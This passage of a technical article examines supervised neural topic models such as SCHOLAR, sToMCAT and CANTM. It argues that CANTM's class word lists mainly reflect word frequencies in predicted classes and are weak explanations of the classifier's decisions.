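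Many neural networks include batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable. In a topic model's decoder, this step shifts the word scores by averages learned from the training texts, so some information about word frequencies ends up outside the topic table. Card and colleagues phased the step out during training so that the finished model's word probabilities depend only on the weights a reader can inspect.

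### Film reviews and immigration news

The background term worked as intended on IMDB film reviews, where "film" and "movie" carried little weight in SCHOLAR's topics, although they are prominent in LDA's. When the researchers removed the term, the topics gave high weight mainly to common words and became more repetitive. Topic coherence scores did not always reflect this. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the version without a background had the highest coherence of all the models, at 0.16 against 0.13 for standard SCHOLAR, when the researchers computed the score from *New York Times* articles.

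SCHOLAR classified the IMDB reviews with 87 per cent accuracy, about the same as logistic regression on the same words and well above supervised LDA. Card and colleagues did not print word lists for positive and negative reviews, so their clearest examples come from the Media Frames Corpus, which contains news articles that annotators had marked for tone. They used the articles about immigration and tried both treatments of the label.

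With tone as an outcome, they ordered eight topics by the probability that an article on the topic is favourable to immigration. The least favourable topic begins "arrested, charged, charges, agents, operation". A topic on "labor, jobs, workers" comes in the middle, and the most favourable one begins "english, language, city, spanish, community". With tone as a covariate and interactions switched on, each topic instead has a basic form and a variant for each side:

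| Basic topic | Variant in anti-immigration articles | Variant in pro-immigration articles |
|---|---|---|
| population, born, percent | jobs, million, illegals | english, newcomers |
| judge, case, court | guilty, charges, man | asylum, court, judge |
| patrol, border, miles | patrol, border | died, authorities, desert |
| guest, worker, workers | bill, border, house | workers, tech, skilled |

These variants show that both sides write about the border, but that the deaths of migrants in the desert are typical of sympathetic articles. The variants also show why one word list per class can be incomplete. With interactions, a word's total deviation depends on the topic, and the general list for the class contains only the part that all topics share.

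In the 2017 paper, Card and colleagues fitted the model to about 13,000 American political blog posts from 2008 and 2009, with ideology as a covariate. Each side was more likely to name the other side's politicians. The words "bush", "cheney" and "rove" were typical of liberal blogs, and "clintons", "hillary" and "ayers" of conservative ones. These lists describe the blogs correctly, but a reader could easily misuse them by taking "bush" as a sign of a conservative author.

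### When the label is missing

During training, the encoder receives the label because it is evidence about the topics. For instance, the word "court" in a favourable article probably belongs to a passage about asylum rather than crime. When the task is to predict the label, it is not available as an input, so Card and colleagues replace it with zeros. With two classes, the label input in training is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the encoder was never trained on the (0, 0) it receives at prediction time.

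Song and colleagues argue that SCHOLAR's latent values become less dependent on the class when the label is missing, and they designed their own classifier to avoid this problem. Suppose that the words of a review contribute 0.4 to one of the encoder's internal values, and that the label adds 1.5 if it is positive and subtracts 1.5 if it is negative. In training, the same words then give 1.9 or −1.1, and the network that predicts the label can learn to rely on the difference. For a new review, the label is missing, so the value is 0.4 whatever the true label, and the network can use only the words' small contribution. Power-sLDA has a similar mismatch between training and use.

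The accuracy on IMDB suggests that the damage there was small, because the words alone evidently moved the topic values enough to separate the classes. The word lists could still mislead readers, because SCHOLAR learns how strongly each topic is tied to a class from topic values that the label helped to produce. A topic may therefore look more closely tied to a class than it is when the model classifies new texts.

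If the label is a covariate, the model does not need zeros. Card and colleagues also use this covariate model as a classifier. They run the document through it once for each possible class and keep the class that gives the highest lower bound on the log probability of the words.

### Which treatment explains a classifier

Covariate weights primarily describe the labelled corpus. They show which words people used in articles that annotators marked as favourable, and they don't depend on any classifier's predictions. They therefore cannot explain a BERT classifier trained on the same articles, because they would be identical whether its predictions were very good or very bad.

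The class deviations can help to explain SCHOLAR itself when it classifies by trying each class in turn, because they then enter directly into the score. As in SAGE, the difference between two classes' deviations for a word indicates which class the word favours. This difference is a less exact guide than in SAGE because the encoder recomputes the topic proportions for each class, and a change in the topics can strengthen or cancel the effect of a deviation.

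When the label is an outcome, SCHOLAR includes a classifier from the start. The encoder turns a text into topic proportions using its own table of 300 numbers per word, and the label network predicts the label from those proportions. Neither uses the topic–word weights B, which determine the words listed for each topic. Replacing every number in B with a random one after training would therefore leave all the predicted labels unchanged.

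Joint training encourages the encoder and decoder to agree. If "desert" has a high weight in the border topic, the decoder reconstructs articles containing "desert" better when the encoder gives them a large share of that topic. But good reconstruction doesn't require the encoder to match the topic's word weights closely. The encoder may respond strongly to a word far down the topic's list, or barely respond to one of the top ten if the other nine usually occur with it.

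The step from topics to classes also adds uncertainty. To measure how favourable a topic is, one gives the label network an imaginary document entirely about that topic. But real articles mix topics, and because the network has a hidden layer, the probability for an even mixture of two topics may fall outside the range between the probabilities for each topic alone.

Card and colleagues evaluated SCHOLAR on how well it predicted unseen words, on coherence and on accuracy, and presented the word lists as a way to explore a collection. A researcher doing that wants a description of the corpus. They did not remove listed words to see whether the predicted labels changed. It would be fairly easy to rank words by their influence on SCHOLAR's predictions by adding each word in the vocabulary to a sample of texts and recording how much the probability of each class changes.

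### sToMCAT

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Topic Modeling with Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Training*, also trained topics and a classifier together, but their encoder never receives the label, which avoids the missing-label problem. Their model, sToMCAT, represents a document by its word frequencies, with less weight on words that occur in many documents. The encoder turns these into topic proportions, and a second network, the generator, turns topic proportions back into word frequencies. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to tell the outputs of the encoder and generator from real examples, while the encoder and generator learn to make this difficult. Training also penalises the model if a document changes when it passes through the encoder and then the generator, or if topic proportions change when they pass through in the reverse order. The classifier predicts the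 label from the encoder's topic proportions, and its errors are also used to train the encoder.

Hu and colleagues compared the model with SCHOLAR and supervised LDA on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, and on the 20 newsgroups. The figures are averages over models with 20 to 100 topics. The coherence columns compare each model with the same model without labels, which for supervised LDA is plain LDA.

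| Model | Accuracy, DBpedia | Accuracy, newsgroups | Coherence without and with labels, DBpedia | Coherence without and with labels, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised LDA | 0.905 | 0.577 | 0.103, 0.069 | 0.064, 0.055 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.934 | 0.585 | 0.066, 0.053 | 0.043, 0.049 |
| sToMCAT | 0.944 | 0.624 | 0.143, 0.166 | 0.066, 0.071 |

Labels made SCHOLAR's topics less coherent on DBpedia and slightly more coherent on the newsgroups, so adding a classifier does not reliably make topics easier to read. sToMCAT improved coherence on both datasets, which Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute to how they balance the parts of the training objective.

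sToMCAT's classifier still doesn't use the topics' word lists to make its predictions. It needs only the encoder, whereas the lists come from the generator. To list a topic's words, one feeds the generator a document made up of that topic alone and takes the most probable words in its output. The penalty on the round trip ties the encoder and generator together more explicitly than SCHOLAR's training does, but like that training, it rewards accurate reconstruction of documents, not an accurate account of the labels. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) describes a different design by Wang and Yang (2020), which uses attention to link a topic model to a recurrent network, a classifier that reads words in order.

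## CANTM: a BERT classifier with a word list for each class

*Classification Aware Neural Topic Model and its Application* (Song, Petrak and colleagues, preprint, June 2020) first described CANTM, the classification-aware neural topic model. CANTM takes in a text through BERT, whereas SCHOLAR and sToMCAT take it in as word counts. An extra part of the model turns the predicted class back into words, and the weights in that part supply the "class-associated topics" that Song and colleagues offer as a global explanation. *PLOS ONE* published a revised version of the paper in February 2021, with different word lists and without some of the experiments.

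### Sorting false claims into ten categories

During the pandemic, fact-checking organisations around the world published debunks, short refutations of false claims, through the CoronaVirusFacts Alliance. Song and colleagues collected the 1,480 English debunks up to 13 April 2020 and recruited 27 volunteers at a hackathon to sort them into ten categories. Nine of the categories come from a Reuters Institute study of 225 false claims, and the tenth is for claims that don't fit the other nine.

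The boundaries between categories are fine. A claim about a home remedy counts as medical advice, but a claim about a new drug belongs with vaccines and tests. A politician's false statement belongs under "prominent actors" only if it is also about a prominent person or company. On the 424 claims that two or more volunteers labelled, they agreed only 51 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.46:

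kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The researchers then removed the two volunteers who lowered agreement the most, along with labels that volunteers had given with little confidence. This left 1,293 claims, with agreement of 73 per cent and a kappa of 0.70. Part of the improvement was to be expected, since the researchers chose whom to remove by the effect on agreement. The final agreement was measured on the 255 claims that still had more than one label. The categories range from 251 claims about public authorities to 43 in the leftover category, so the classifier had few examples of some classes.

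The intended users included staff of the news agency Agence France-Presse and of First Draft, an organisation that worked against misinformation. First Draft wanted to use the classifier to find "data deficits", subjects on which people look for credible information and find little. *People are Using Facebook and Instagram as Search Engines* (Price, 2020) quotes First Draft on a dashboard it was building for this purpose with the University of Sheffield, where most of the CANTM team worked. Such a dashboard doesn't need the word lists, because it uses only the predicted categories.

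The classifier's input for each claim is a summary of the claim and the fact-checkers' explanation of why it is false, 23 words on average. Fact-checkers write both, so the classifier learns more from their language than from the language of the people who spread the claims. Some of the fact-checkers' language appears in the word lists.

### The six modules

CANTM consists of two variational autoencoders, M1 and M2, and a classifier between them. Song and colleagues divide it into six modules:

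1. The first encoder starts with BERT, which converts the text into a summary vector h, a list of 768 numbers. Two linear layers turn h into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of 50 latent values z, which the program then draws at random, as in other variational autoencoders.
2. The first word decoder computes a probability for each of the 2,000 words in the vocabulary, as softmax(zR + b). The table R has a row of word weights for each latent value, and b holds one constant per word. The softmax function turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.
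3. The classifier applies one more layer and a softmax to z. The result, ŷ, is a list of ten probabilities, one per category.
4. The class-to-word decoder reconstructs the text's words from ŷ alone, as softmax(ŷR_ct + b). The table R_ct has a row for each category, with a weight for every word. The ten highest weights in a row give the class word list.
5. The second encoder takes in h together with ŷ and produces latent values of its own, z_s.
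6. The second decoder has two outputs. One predicts ŷ from z_s and is used only in training. The other merges ŷ and z_s into a vector t and computes word probabilities as softmax(tR_s + b).

Suppose the classifier gives a claim a probability of 0.8 for conspiracies and 0.2 for virus origins, and "lab" has a weight of 3 in the conspiracy row of R_ct and 1 in the origins row. The score of "lab" is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6, plus its constant in b. Because its input is only ten numbers, this decoder can do little more than give each category its typical vocabulary.

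To label a new claim, a trained CANTM needs only the first encoder and the classifier, and it uses the means μ without the random noise. The decoders matter during training and afterwards supply the word lists, of which there are three sets:

| Name of the lists | Weights | What the decoder starts from | Number of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification-regularised topics | R | latent values z | 50 |
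| Class-associated topics | R_ct | class probabilities ŷ | 10 |
| Classification-aware topics | R_s | z_s and ŷ merged | 50 |

Only the class-associated topics give each category its own word list. M2 avoids SCHOLAR's problem with missing labels because it receives the classifier's prediction both in training and in use. The researchers can therefore freeze M1 and train M2 on new, unlabelled debunks to pick up themes that emerged later.

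### The loss and the weight of the label

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = λ × (classification loss) − ELBO(words) − ELBO(words, ŷ) − log p(words | ŷ).

The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. A variational autoencoder maximises its ELBO (evidence lower bound), which is a reconstruction term minus a KL penalty. The first ELBO belongs to M1 and the second to M2. The last term trains the class-to-word decoder, and it is high when the decoder can give the text's words high probability from the predicted class probabilities alone.

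Song and colleagues set λ to the size of the vocabulary divided by the number of classes, which is 2,000/10 = 200 for the COVID-19 claims. This weights classification heavily. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over the ten categories would have a classification loss of log 10, about 2.3, or 460 after multiplying by λ. An average text has 19 words left after filtering, and reconstructing them adds about 126 to the loss at the model's reported performance. The loss includes three such reconstructions, so the words can't outweigh the label the way they can in supervised LDA. For prediction-constrained topic models, Hughes and colleagues suggested starting with a λ near the number of words in a document, and CANTM's is about ten times that. Song and colleagues give no results for other values, so it is hard to tell how much the predictions or the word lists depend on λ.

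### Accuracy on claims and film reviews

The researchers tested CANTM by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the claims into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the categories, so small categories count as much as large ones. Perplexity measures how well a topic model predicts words, and lower is better. The coherence scores appear only in the preprint.

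| Model (2020) | Accuracy, % | Macro-F1, % | Perplexity | Topic coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.78 | 54.19 | – | – |
| SCHOLAR | 48.17 | 36.40 | 2,947 | 0.25 |
| LDA | – | – | 8,518 | 0.12 |
| CANTM | 63.34 | 55.48 | 749 | 0.14 |

The table is useful for comparing CANTM with a similar BERT-era classifier. Language models have improved enormously since 2020, so it is a poor guide to how well a program could sort such claims today.

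CANTM classified about 59 more of the 1,293 claims correctly than BERT did. Its macro-F1 was only 1.3 points higher, while the scores for single categories varied by more than six points on average from one part of the data to another. CANTM did much better than BERT on conspiracies, with an F1 of 60 against 50, and on vaccines, with 72 against 65. It did slightly worse on virus transmission and virus origins. For both models, the researchers trained only the last of BERT's 12 layers. That makes the comparison even, but a BERT classifier with all its layers trained might have scored higher.

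Song and colleagues attribute the gain to the latent values. The classifier learns from random draws of z, so it never gets exactly the same numbers twice for a text, which makes a small training set harder to memorise. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test CANTM without its decoders. The BERT baseline has an extra layer of 50 values to match z, but it lacks both the random draws and the topic model, so these results don't show whether learning topics helped the predictions.

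The researchers also point out that CANTM's accuracy is higher than the 51 per cent agreement among the volunteers before cleaning. This comparison favours the model, because they trained and tested it on the cleaned labels, for which agreement was 73 per cent. A better sign is that CANTM did poorly on the three categories on which the volunteers agreed least. It found only 2 per cent of the claims in the leftover category, 31 per cent of those about the public's reaction and 41 per cent of those about virus transmission.

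With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, a model that gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 2,000. SCHOLAR and LDA both did worse than that. Song and colleagues suggest that LDA suffered from the small dataset and the short texts. They also computed perplexity from the ELBO, which includes a KL penalty. This penalty raises perplexity more in short texts, because in a text of 19 words it is divided among very few words. CANTM's 749 is clearly better, but it mostly measures how well the model predicts words in very short texts.

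The differences are smaller on the IMDB film reviews, which are longer and far more numerous. CANTM classified 90.00 per cent of the 25,000 test reviews correctly, BERT 89.54 per cent and SCHOLAR 87 per cent. Song and colleagues took the SCHOLAR figure from Card and colleagues. LDA had a lower perplexity than CANTM on these reviews, 1,508 against 1,786. CANTM's design seems to help a BERT classifier most when labelled texts are scarce, as they were in April 2020.

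### The published word lists

The preprint and the journal version both print the top ten words for each class, though the journal version omits the leftover category. Five of the categories look like this:

| Category | Preprint, 2020 | Journal version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracies | coronavirus, chinese, covid, virus, lab, wuhan, outbreak, new, china, posts | virus, new, evidence, chinese, created, says, novel, video, also, predicted |
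| Virus origins | coronavirus, shows, video, bat, wuhan, novel, source, outbreak, virus, taken | china, outbreak, covid-19, new, market, also, novel, indonesia, shows, claim |
| Medical advice | coronavirus, cure, experts, novel, prevent, water, evidence, kill, scientific, hot | coronavirus, water, evidence, prevent, covid-19, experts, health, novel, symptoms, claims |
| Vaccines and treatments | cure, vaccine, new, covid, developed, novel, scientists, claimed, coronavirus, claims | covid-19, vaccine, novel, claim, testing, disease, said, trump, march, new |
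| Public authorities | china, government, people, claim, india, march, facebook, coronavirus, outbreak, covid | covid-19, president, india, china, patients, people, ministry, social, police, u.s. |

Every list has words that fit its category, such as "lab" for conspiracies, "bat" for virus origins and "water" for medical advice. But many of the words would fit any category. In the preprint, "coronavirus" is on eight of the ten lists and "video" is on six. In the journal version, "novel" is on seven of the nine lists. Words like "evidence", "experts" and "claim" probably come from the fact-checkers' explanations.

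The preprint's lists for conspiracies and virus origins share four words: "coronavirus", "virus", "wuhan" and "outbreak". The classifier also confuses the two categories. According to an appendix to the March 2021 revision of *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model and its Application* (2020), the classifier labelled 12 of the 97 conspiracy claims as virus origins and 10 of the 63 claims about virus origins as conspiracies. The four shared words would do little to explain why a claim about Wuhan went into one category and not the other.

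Song and colleagues draw attention to the words that fit each class. In the preprint, they single out "hot", the tenth word for medical advice, as a sign that temperature is closely connected with that category. In the journal version, they give "president" and "ministry" as the top words for public authorities. These are the second and seventh words on the list, which begins with "covid-19" and has "india" and "china" between the two. Almost anyone would pick out the words that make sense, but this makes a list look more informative about the classifier than it may be.

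The preprint's word lists in the table come from the original training on labelled claims. For the journal version's lists, Song and colleagues froze the trained M1 encoder and classifier and retrained the class-to-word decoder and M2 on unlabelled debunks from January to June 2020. This retraining can change every word on the lists without changing any predictions. Only three of the ten words for conspiracies are the same in both versions.

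The word lists can change a lot when the decoder is retrained on new debunks, even though the classifier has not changed at all. This is odd if the lists are meant to show how the classifier works. They can count as a global explanation if that means a description of how the classifier behaves over a particular body of texts. But then each list holds only for the batch of debunks on which the decoder was last trained, and readers need to know which batch that was. The new lists are still useful for learning what people were claiming in those six months.

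### When coherence rewards boilerplate

The preprint contains a useful warning about topic coherence. Song and colleagues computed it as NPMI, normalised pointwise mutual information, over the ten top words of each topic. For two words a and b, with p the share of texts in which they occur,

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b).

The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. A topic's coherence is the average score over pairs of its words.

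CANTM's most coherent topic, scoring 0.50, was "please, patents, link, ecuador, patent, read, click, full, article, guayaquil". Most of these words evidently come from invitations to click on a link and read the full article, or name the places the articles were about. The least coherent topic, scoring 0.04, was "cure, proven, met, protection, leader, pope, aajtak, within, elizabeth, developed", which Song and colleagues easily recognised as a mixture of medical advice and prominent actors. SCHOLAR's results were similar, and its most coherent topic, scoring 0.58, also consisted of "article", "link", "read", "please" and "click".

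This follows from the formula. If "click" and "guayaquil" each occur in 2 per cent of the texts, and always together, their NPMI is log(0.02/0.0004) / −log 0.02, which is 1. If "cure" and "water" each occur in 5 per cent of the texts and together in 0.5 per cent, their NPMI is only 0.13, even though they occur together twice as often as chance would predict. A stock phrase will therefore score higher than a real theme whose words people combine in many ways.

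These are classification-aware topics from M2, so the finding does not directly concern the class word lists. It also rests on the researchers' own reading of a few extreme cases, and they report no statistic for the relation between coherence and readability across all 50 topics. They thought coherence might work better for models without labels, such as LDA, whose least coherent topic was hard to interpret.

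They acknowledge that their reading of the 0.04 topic depended on knowing the ten categories. Coherence is a poor measure of whether a topic is meaningful, but the people who built the model are not neutral judges either, since such knowledge can lead a reader to see more in a topic than its words support. For example, an appendix to the revised *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model and its Application* presents the topic "demonstration, nih, dies, kill, nature, human, iraq, someone, war, encourage" as a conspiracy theory that the virus was made in a laboratory as a weapon, although the ten words do not include "virus", "laboratory" or "weapon".

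### What Song and colleagues claim

In both versions, Song and colleagues call the classifier self-explaining because it shares the latent values z with the topic model. They add that the class-associated topics map words directly to classes and so provide a "'global' explanation of the classifier". The conclusion more cautiously describes the classification-aware topics, which are M2's, as "a proxy explanation of classifier decisions". The word "proxy" leaves open the possibility that the real reasons are different. Song and colleagues define neither phrase, and they do not say what result would show that a list was a bad explanation.

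Song and colleagues make two further remarks only in the preprint. They say that the class-associated topics show how words are distributed in the training texts of each class, which is a much safer claim than the one about the classifier. They also say that the lists "could be potentially used to check the biases of the trained classifier". Word distributions in the training texts are not enough for that, because a word reveals a bias of the classifier only if it affects the predictions.

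Song and colleagues tested how well CANTM predicts categories and words, but they did not test the lists as explanations. They did not remove the listed words from claims to see whether the predictions changed, or compare the lists with the output of post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which were both available by then. They mention BERT's attention weights as another possible source of explanations but leave them outside the scope of the work. Their code is public in GateNLP's *CANTM* repository, which has scripts for training the model and most of the baselines and for updating the topics, so other researchers could run a word-removal test with fairly little work.

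There is also no report of whether the lists helped journalists, although professionals at Agence France-Presse and First Draft had access to the classifier, and it would be rash to assume that they did. *Beyond Transparency*, a study of explanations in AI-supported fact-checking with 406 participants, including journalists, found that explanations made a system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve people's performance and sometimes made them overconfident. The study did not involve CANTM's lists, but they were meant for the same kind of user.

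### Later uses of CANTM

Most later work with CANTM uses its predictions but not its word lists. In the journal version, Song and colleagues ran it on 7,609 debunks from the first half of 2020. Conspiracy theories were the largest category at the start of the year, but claims about public authorities became the largest after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. In *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked*, Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton (2021) examined 10,381 debunks from 2020 and found that 1,070 covered claims similar to ones another organisation had already debunked. CANTM assigned a third of these repeated claims to medical advice. Both studies rely on CANTM's labels, more than a third of which were wrong in testing, and neither provides evidence for or against the word lists.

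Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained CANTM on reports of armed conflict in *Classification-Aware Neural Topic Model Combined With Interpretable Analysis*. CANTM was barely more accurate than BERT, and they objected to neutral words such as "report" and "city" in its class word lists.

The most interesting case is *Classifying COVID-19 Vaccine Narratives* (2022), in which Li, Scarton and colleagues did use the lists to explain errors. They sorted about 800 posts on vaccines into seven classes, among them conspiracies, personal freedom, and politics and economics. CANTM reached an accuracy of 77 per cent, against 75 for BERT and 66 for SCHOLAR. When they replaced BERT with a larger version already trained on tweets about COVID-19, accuracy rose to 80 per cent without the topic model and 84 per cent with it. CANTM therefore kept its advantage on small datasets in a second task, though two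 of the four authors had also worked on the original model.

One misclassified post portrays Bill Gates as calling for the planet's depopulation and then offering to save lives with a vaccine. The classifier labeled it politics and economics instead of conspiracies. Li and colleagues suspected that Gates's name had caused the error, and found "Gates" among the top five words for politics and economics. "Trump" was also strongly associated with that class, which they took as confirmation that names had caused the misclassification of another post, about compulsory vaccination, that mentioned Trump and Biden.

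This is the bias check that the preprint had proposed, and the lists did point Li and colleagues to a plausible cause, the name "Bill Gates". The lists are weaker evidence that the name was in fact the cause. Li and colleagues also say that Gates often came up in training posts about economics, so his name could rank high on that list whether or not the classifier relied on it. They could have deleted "Bill Gates" from the post and run the classifier again, but they report no such test.

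## What CANTM's class words measure

CANTM's equations imply that a name such as "Gates" can rank high on a class's word list merely because it is common in the texts the classifier assigns to that class. Song and colleagues do not work out what their word weights converge to, but the following derivation uses only their published equations.

### Word frequencies in the predicted class

The lists come from the table R_ct, and the class-to-word decoder computes word probabilities as softmax(ŷR_ct + b) from the predicted class probabilities ŷ. If the classifier is almost certain that a text belongs to class c, then ŷ is close to 1 for c and close to 0 for every other class. The decoder then uses only the row R_c, and gives all such texts the same word probabilities:

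p_c = softmax(R_c + b).

Training adjusts the weights to make the words in these texts as probable as possible. Let n_c(w) be the number of times that word w occurs in the texts predicted as class c, N_c the total number of words in those texts, and f_c(w) = n_c(w)/N_c the word's frequency. Training then maximises

sum over w of n_c(w) × log p_c(w) = −N_c × KL(f_c, p_c) + a term that doesn't depend on the weights.

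The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible weights therefore give

p_c(w) = n_c(w) / N_c.

The decoder has a separate weight for every word in every class, so training can bring a word's probability in a class close to its share of the words in the texts predicted as that class. If the texts predicted as conspiracies contain 1,000 words and 90 of them are "covid", training pushes the probability of "covid" for that class towards 0.09.

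Few predictions are completely certain. In the general case, the weights are at their best when, for every class c and word w,

sum over texts of ŷ_c × (actual count of w − expected count of w) = 0,

where the expected count is the length of the text times the probability that the decoder gives to w. A text with a probability of 0.8 for conspiracies and 0.2 for virus origins therefore counts four times as much towards the conspiracy row as towards the origins row.

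These equations use only the word counts of the texts and the predicted probabilities. Suppose one classifier responds to "vaccine" and another to "dose", but both give the same probabilities for every text in the collection. The equations for their word weights are then identical, so the lists cannot show which word each classifier relies on.

The derivation describes the result of training to convergence, but CANTM's training may stop well before that. According to an appendix by Song and colleagues, training ends when the classification loss has not fallen for four passes through the texts, whether or not the word decoder has converged. With their settings, each step changes a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, and one pass takes about 32 steps. A weight therefore needs about 30 passes to rise by 1, which makes a word 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. The published lists may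 come from a decoder that had only partly learned the frequencies.

The equations are also ambiguous. Song and colleagues describe their softmax as a "sigmoid activation normalised by softmax function". Taken literally, this would first map every score to between 0 and 1, so no word could be more than 2.7 times as probable as another. Perplexity on the film reviews, which have a 5,000-word vocabulary, could then not fall below about 1,840. But *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model and its Application* reports 1,786, so the literal reading cannot be right for that experiment. For the COVID-19 claims the minimum would be about 736, and the reported 749 is consistent with either reading. If the literal reading applied there, the decoder could not match the frequencies closely, but it would still learn only from word counts and predicted probabilities.

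### Why the ranking is partly arbitrary

The decoder's probabilities depend on R_ct and b together, whereas Song and colleagues rank the words by R_ct alone. This matters because the class probabilities in ŷ sum to one. If one adds the same list of numbers v, with one number per word, to every row of R_ct and subtracts it from b, the two changes cancel out:

ŷ(R_ct + v) + (b − v) = ŷR_ct + b.

Suppose that "coronavirus" has a weight of 5 in every row, while "lab" has a weight of 4 in the conspiracy row and 1 in the others, and that both words have a constant of 0. "Coronavirus" then ranks above "lab" on the conspiracy list. Subtracting 5 from all the weights of "coronavirus" and adding 5 to its constant leaves the decoder's probabilities exactly the same, but "coronavirus" now has a weight of 0 and ranks below "lab".

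The texts therefore determine how a word's weight differs from one class to another, apart from a constant shared by all words, but not the order of the words within a row. In this example, the weight of "lab" is 3 higher for conspiracies than for virus origins in both versions, and the weight of "coronavirus" is the same for both classes.

In practice, the starting values and the training algorithm determine how much of a word's general frequency goes into b and how much into the rows. Song and colleagues used Adam, an algorithm that takes steps of similar size for weights with large and small gradients. When a word is common in every class, Adam should therefore raise its constant and its weight in each row at about the same time. This may be why "coronavirus" is on eight of the ten lists in the preprint.

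Two other rankings would not have this problem. Ranking by R_c + b gives the most frequent words of the class. Ranking by R_c minus the average of all the rows gives the words that are unusually frequent in the class compared with other classes. SCHOLAR gets something close to the second ranking by setting its background term from the word frequencies of the whole collection.

### The prediction does not need the decoder

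To label a new text, CANTM passes BERT's summary vector h through two linear layers, which produce the 50 means μ and then a score for each class. With W and A for the tables of weights in the two layers and k and a for their constants,

scores = A(Wh + k) + a = (AW)h + (Ak + a).

Two consecutive linear layers can be combined into one, so the trained classifier is equivalent to BERT followed by a single linear layer with 10 × 768 weights and ten constants, or 7,690 numbers. With that layer in place, one could delete the 50 latent values and all the word decoders and get the same label for every text. The 50 values also don't restrict what the classifier can do, because ten scores need no more than ten values.

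The classifier therefore does not need the latent values it shares with the topic model, even though Song and colleagues call it self-explaining because it shares those values. The team's online version, GATE Cloud's *COVID-19 Claim Categoriser*, returns a category for each claim and the words that received the most attention. Its description does not mention class word lists.

The decoders might still have influenced the classifier during training. The loss includes log p(words | ŷ), which depends on the classifier's output, so ordinary training would adjust the classifier slightly so that its class probabilities predict words better. A single command can block this signal, but Song and colleagues do not report in the papers whether they used one. The signal is probably weak anyway, because the classification loss is multiplied by 200. Raising the probability of the correct category from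 0.8 to 0.9 therefore lowers the total loss by about 24. Reconstructing the words of an average text contributes about 126, so this part of the loss would have to fall by almost a fifth to make as much difference.

Even if the influence were strong, the listed words would play no part in computing the prediction from the text. A strong influence would mean that the classifier had learned to separate texts with different vocabularies, but it would not show which words the classifier uses to do so. The question of influence hardly arises for the lists in the journal version, because the researchers had already frozen the classifier's weights when they retrained the decoder.

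### Words that can never be listed

BERT reads the whole text, but the decoder only has to reconstruct a filtered version of it. According to the appendix, the filter removes punctuation, words of fewer than three characters, anything containing a number, and every word on a standard list of stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). It then limits the vocabulary to 2,000 words.

The standard stop-word list includes "not", so "the vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is not safe" both reduce to "vaccine" and "safe" for the decoder, although BERT can distinguish them. Even if "not" changed the predicted category of hundreds of claims, it would not appear in any list of class words. The same rules exclude "5G", although Song and colleagues mention in their introduction that people burned 5G masts because of claims that they cause COVID-19.

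The filtering can also distort the meaning of the words that remain. "Evidence" is on the medical advice list in both versions of the paper, probably because fact-checkers write that there is no evidence for a claim and the "no" is filtered out. A reader might instead take it to mean that false medical claims tend to cite evidence.

### Frequency, ratio and removal

An invented example shows how far frequency and influence can diverge. A classifier labels a text "vaccine" if it contains the word "vaccine" or the word "jab", and ignores everything else. It labels 100 texts "vaccine", of which 70 contain "vaccine" and the other 30 contain "jab". It gives another 100 texts a different label, so none of those contains either word. All the texts have the same length, and no word occurs twice in a text. "Covid" and "trump" occur in both groups:

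| Word | Of 100 texts labelled "vaccine" | Of 100 other texts | Smoothed ratio | Labels changed by removing the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covid | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 0 |
| vaccine | 70 | 0 | 71.0 | 70 |
| trump | 40 | 10 | 3.7 | 0 |
| jab | 30 | 0 | 31.0 | 30 |

The smoothed ratio is the first count plus one, divided by the second count plus one. Adding one avoids division by zero.

Ranked by frequency, the words are "covid", "vaccine", "trump" and "jab". Deleting "trump" from all 40 texts would not change any label, but someone who saw only the top three words would conclude that the classifier connects Trump with vaccines, and would not learn about "jab".

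Ranking by ratio gives "vaccine", "jab", "trump", "covid", which is a much better list. CANTM's decoder could produce either list from the same data. The rows of R_ct rank words by frequency if the constants in b are all zero, and by ratio if b contains each word's average log frequency in the two groups, given some smoothing for the zero counts. The decoder assigns the same probabilities in both cases.

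The ratio works here only because no other word is as closely tied to the class as "vaccine" and "jab". Suppose "dose" also occurs in 60 of the vaccine texts and in none of the others. Its ratio would be 61, almost twice that of "jab", but removing it would not change the classifier's predictions. A ratio filters out words that are common in all the texts, but it cannot distinguish a word the classifier uses from one that merely occurs in the same texts.

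A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all inputs, so it should reflect how often a word occurs, but only if the word has some effect on the label. Removing "vaccine" or "jab" always changes the label of a text that contains it, so the two words have the same effect on the texts they occur in. But "vaccine" occurs in more texts, so removing it changes more labels in total.

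### What the published lists look like

The lists in the journal version look much more like frequency rankings than ratio rankings. "Novel", presumably from "novel coronavirus", is on seven of the nine lists, and a word cannot be highly distinctive of seven categories at once. The other two lists are for public authorities and community spread, which together had 3,199 of the 7,609 debunks that Song and colleagues classified for the first half of 2020. Even if "novel" never occurred in those two categories, it would be only about 1.7 times as frequent in the remaining debunks as in the whole collection, assuming texts of similar length. Many words specific to one category would have far higher ratios and would push "novel" out of the top ten.

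In the journal version, the eighth word for the vaccines and treatments class is "trump". As in the invented example, the word could appear there whether the classifier responds to the name or ignores it.

Comparing the two versions shows how much the lists depend on the texts and settings used to train the decoder. These are the words that each category has in both versions:

| Category | Words on both the 2020 and 2021 lists | Number, out of ten |
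|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | coronavirus, evidence, experts, novel, prevent, water | 6 |
| Public reaction | outbreak, show, shows, times, video | 5 |
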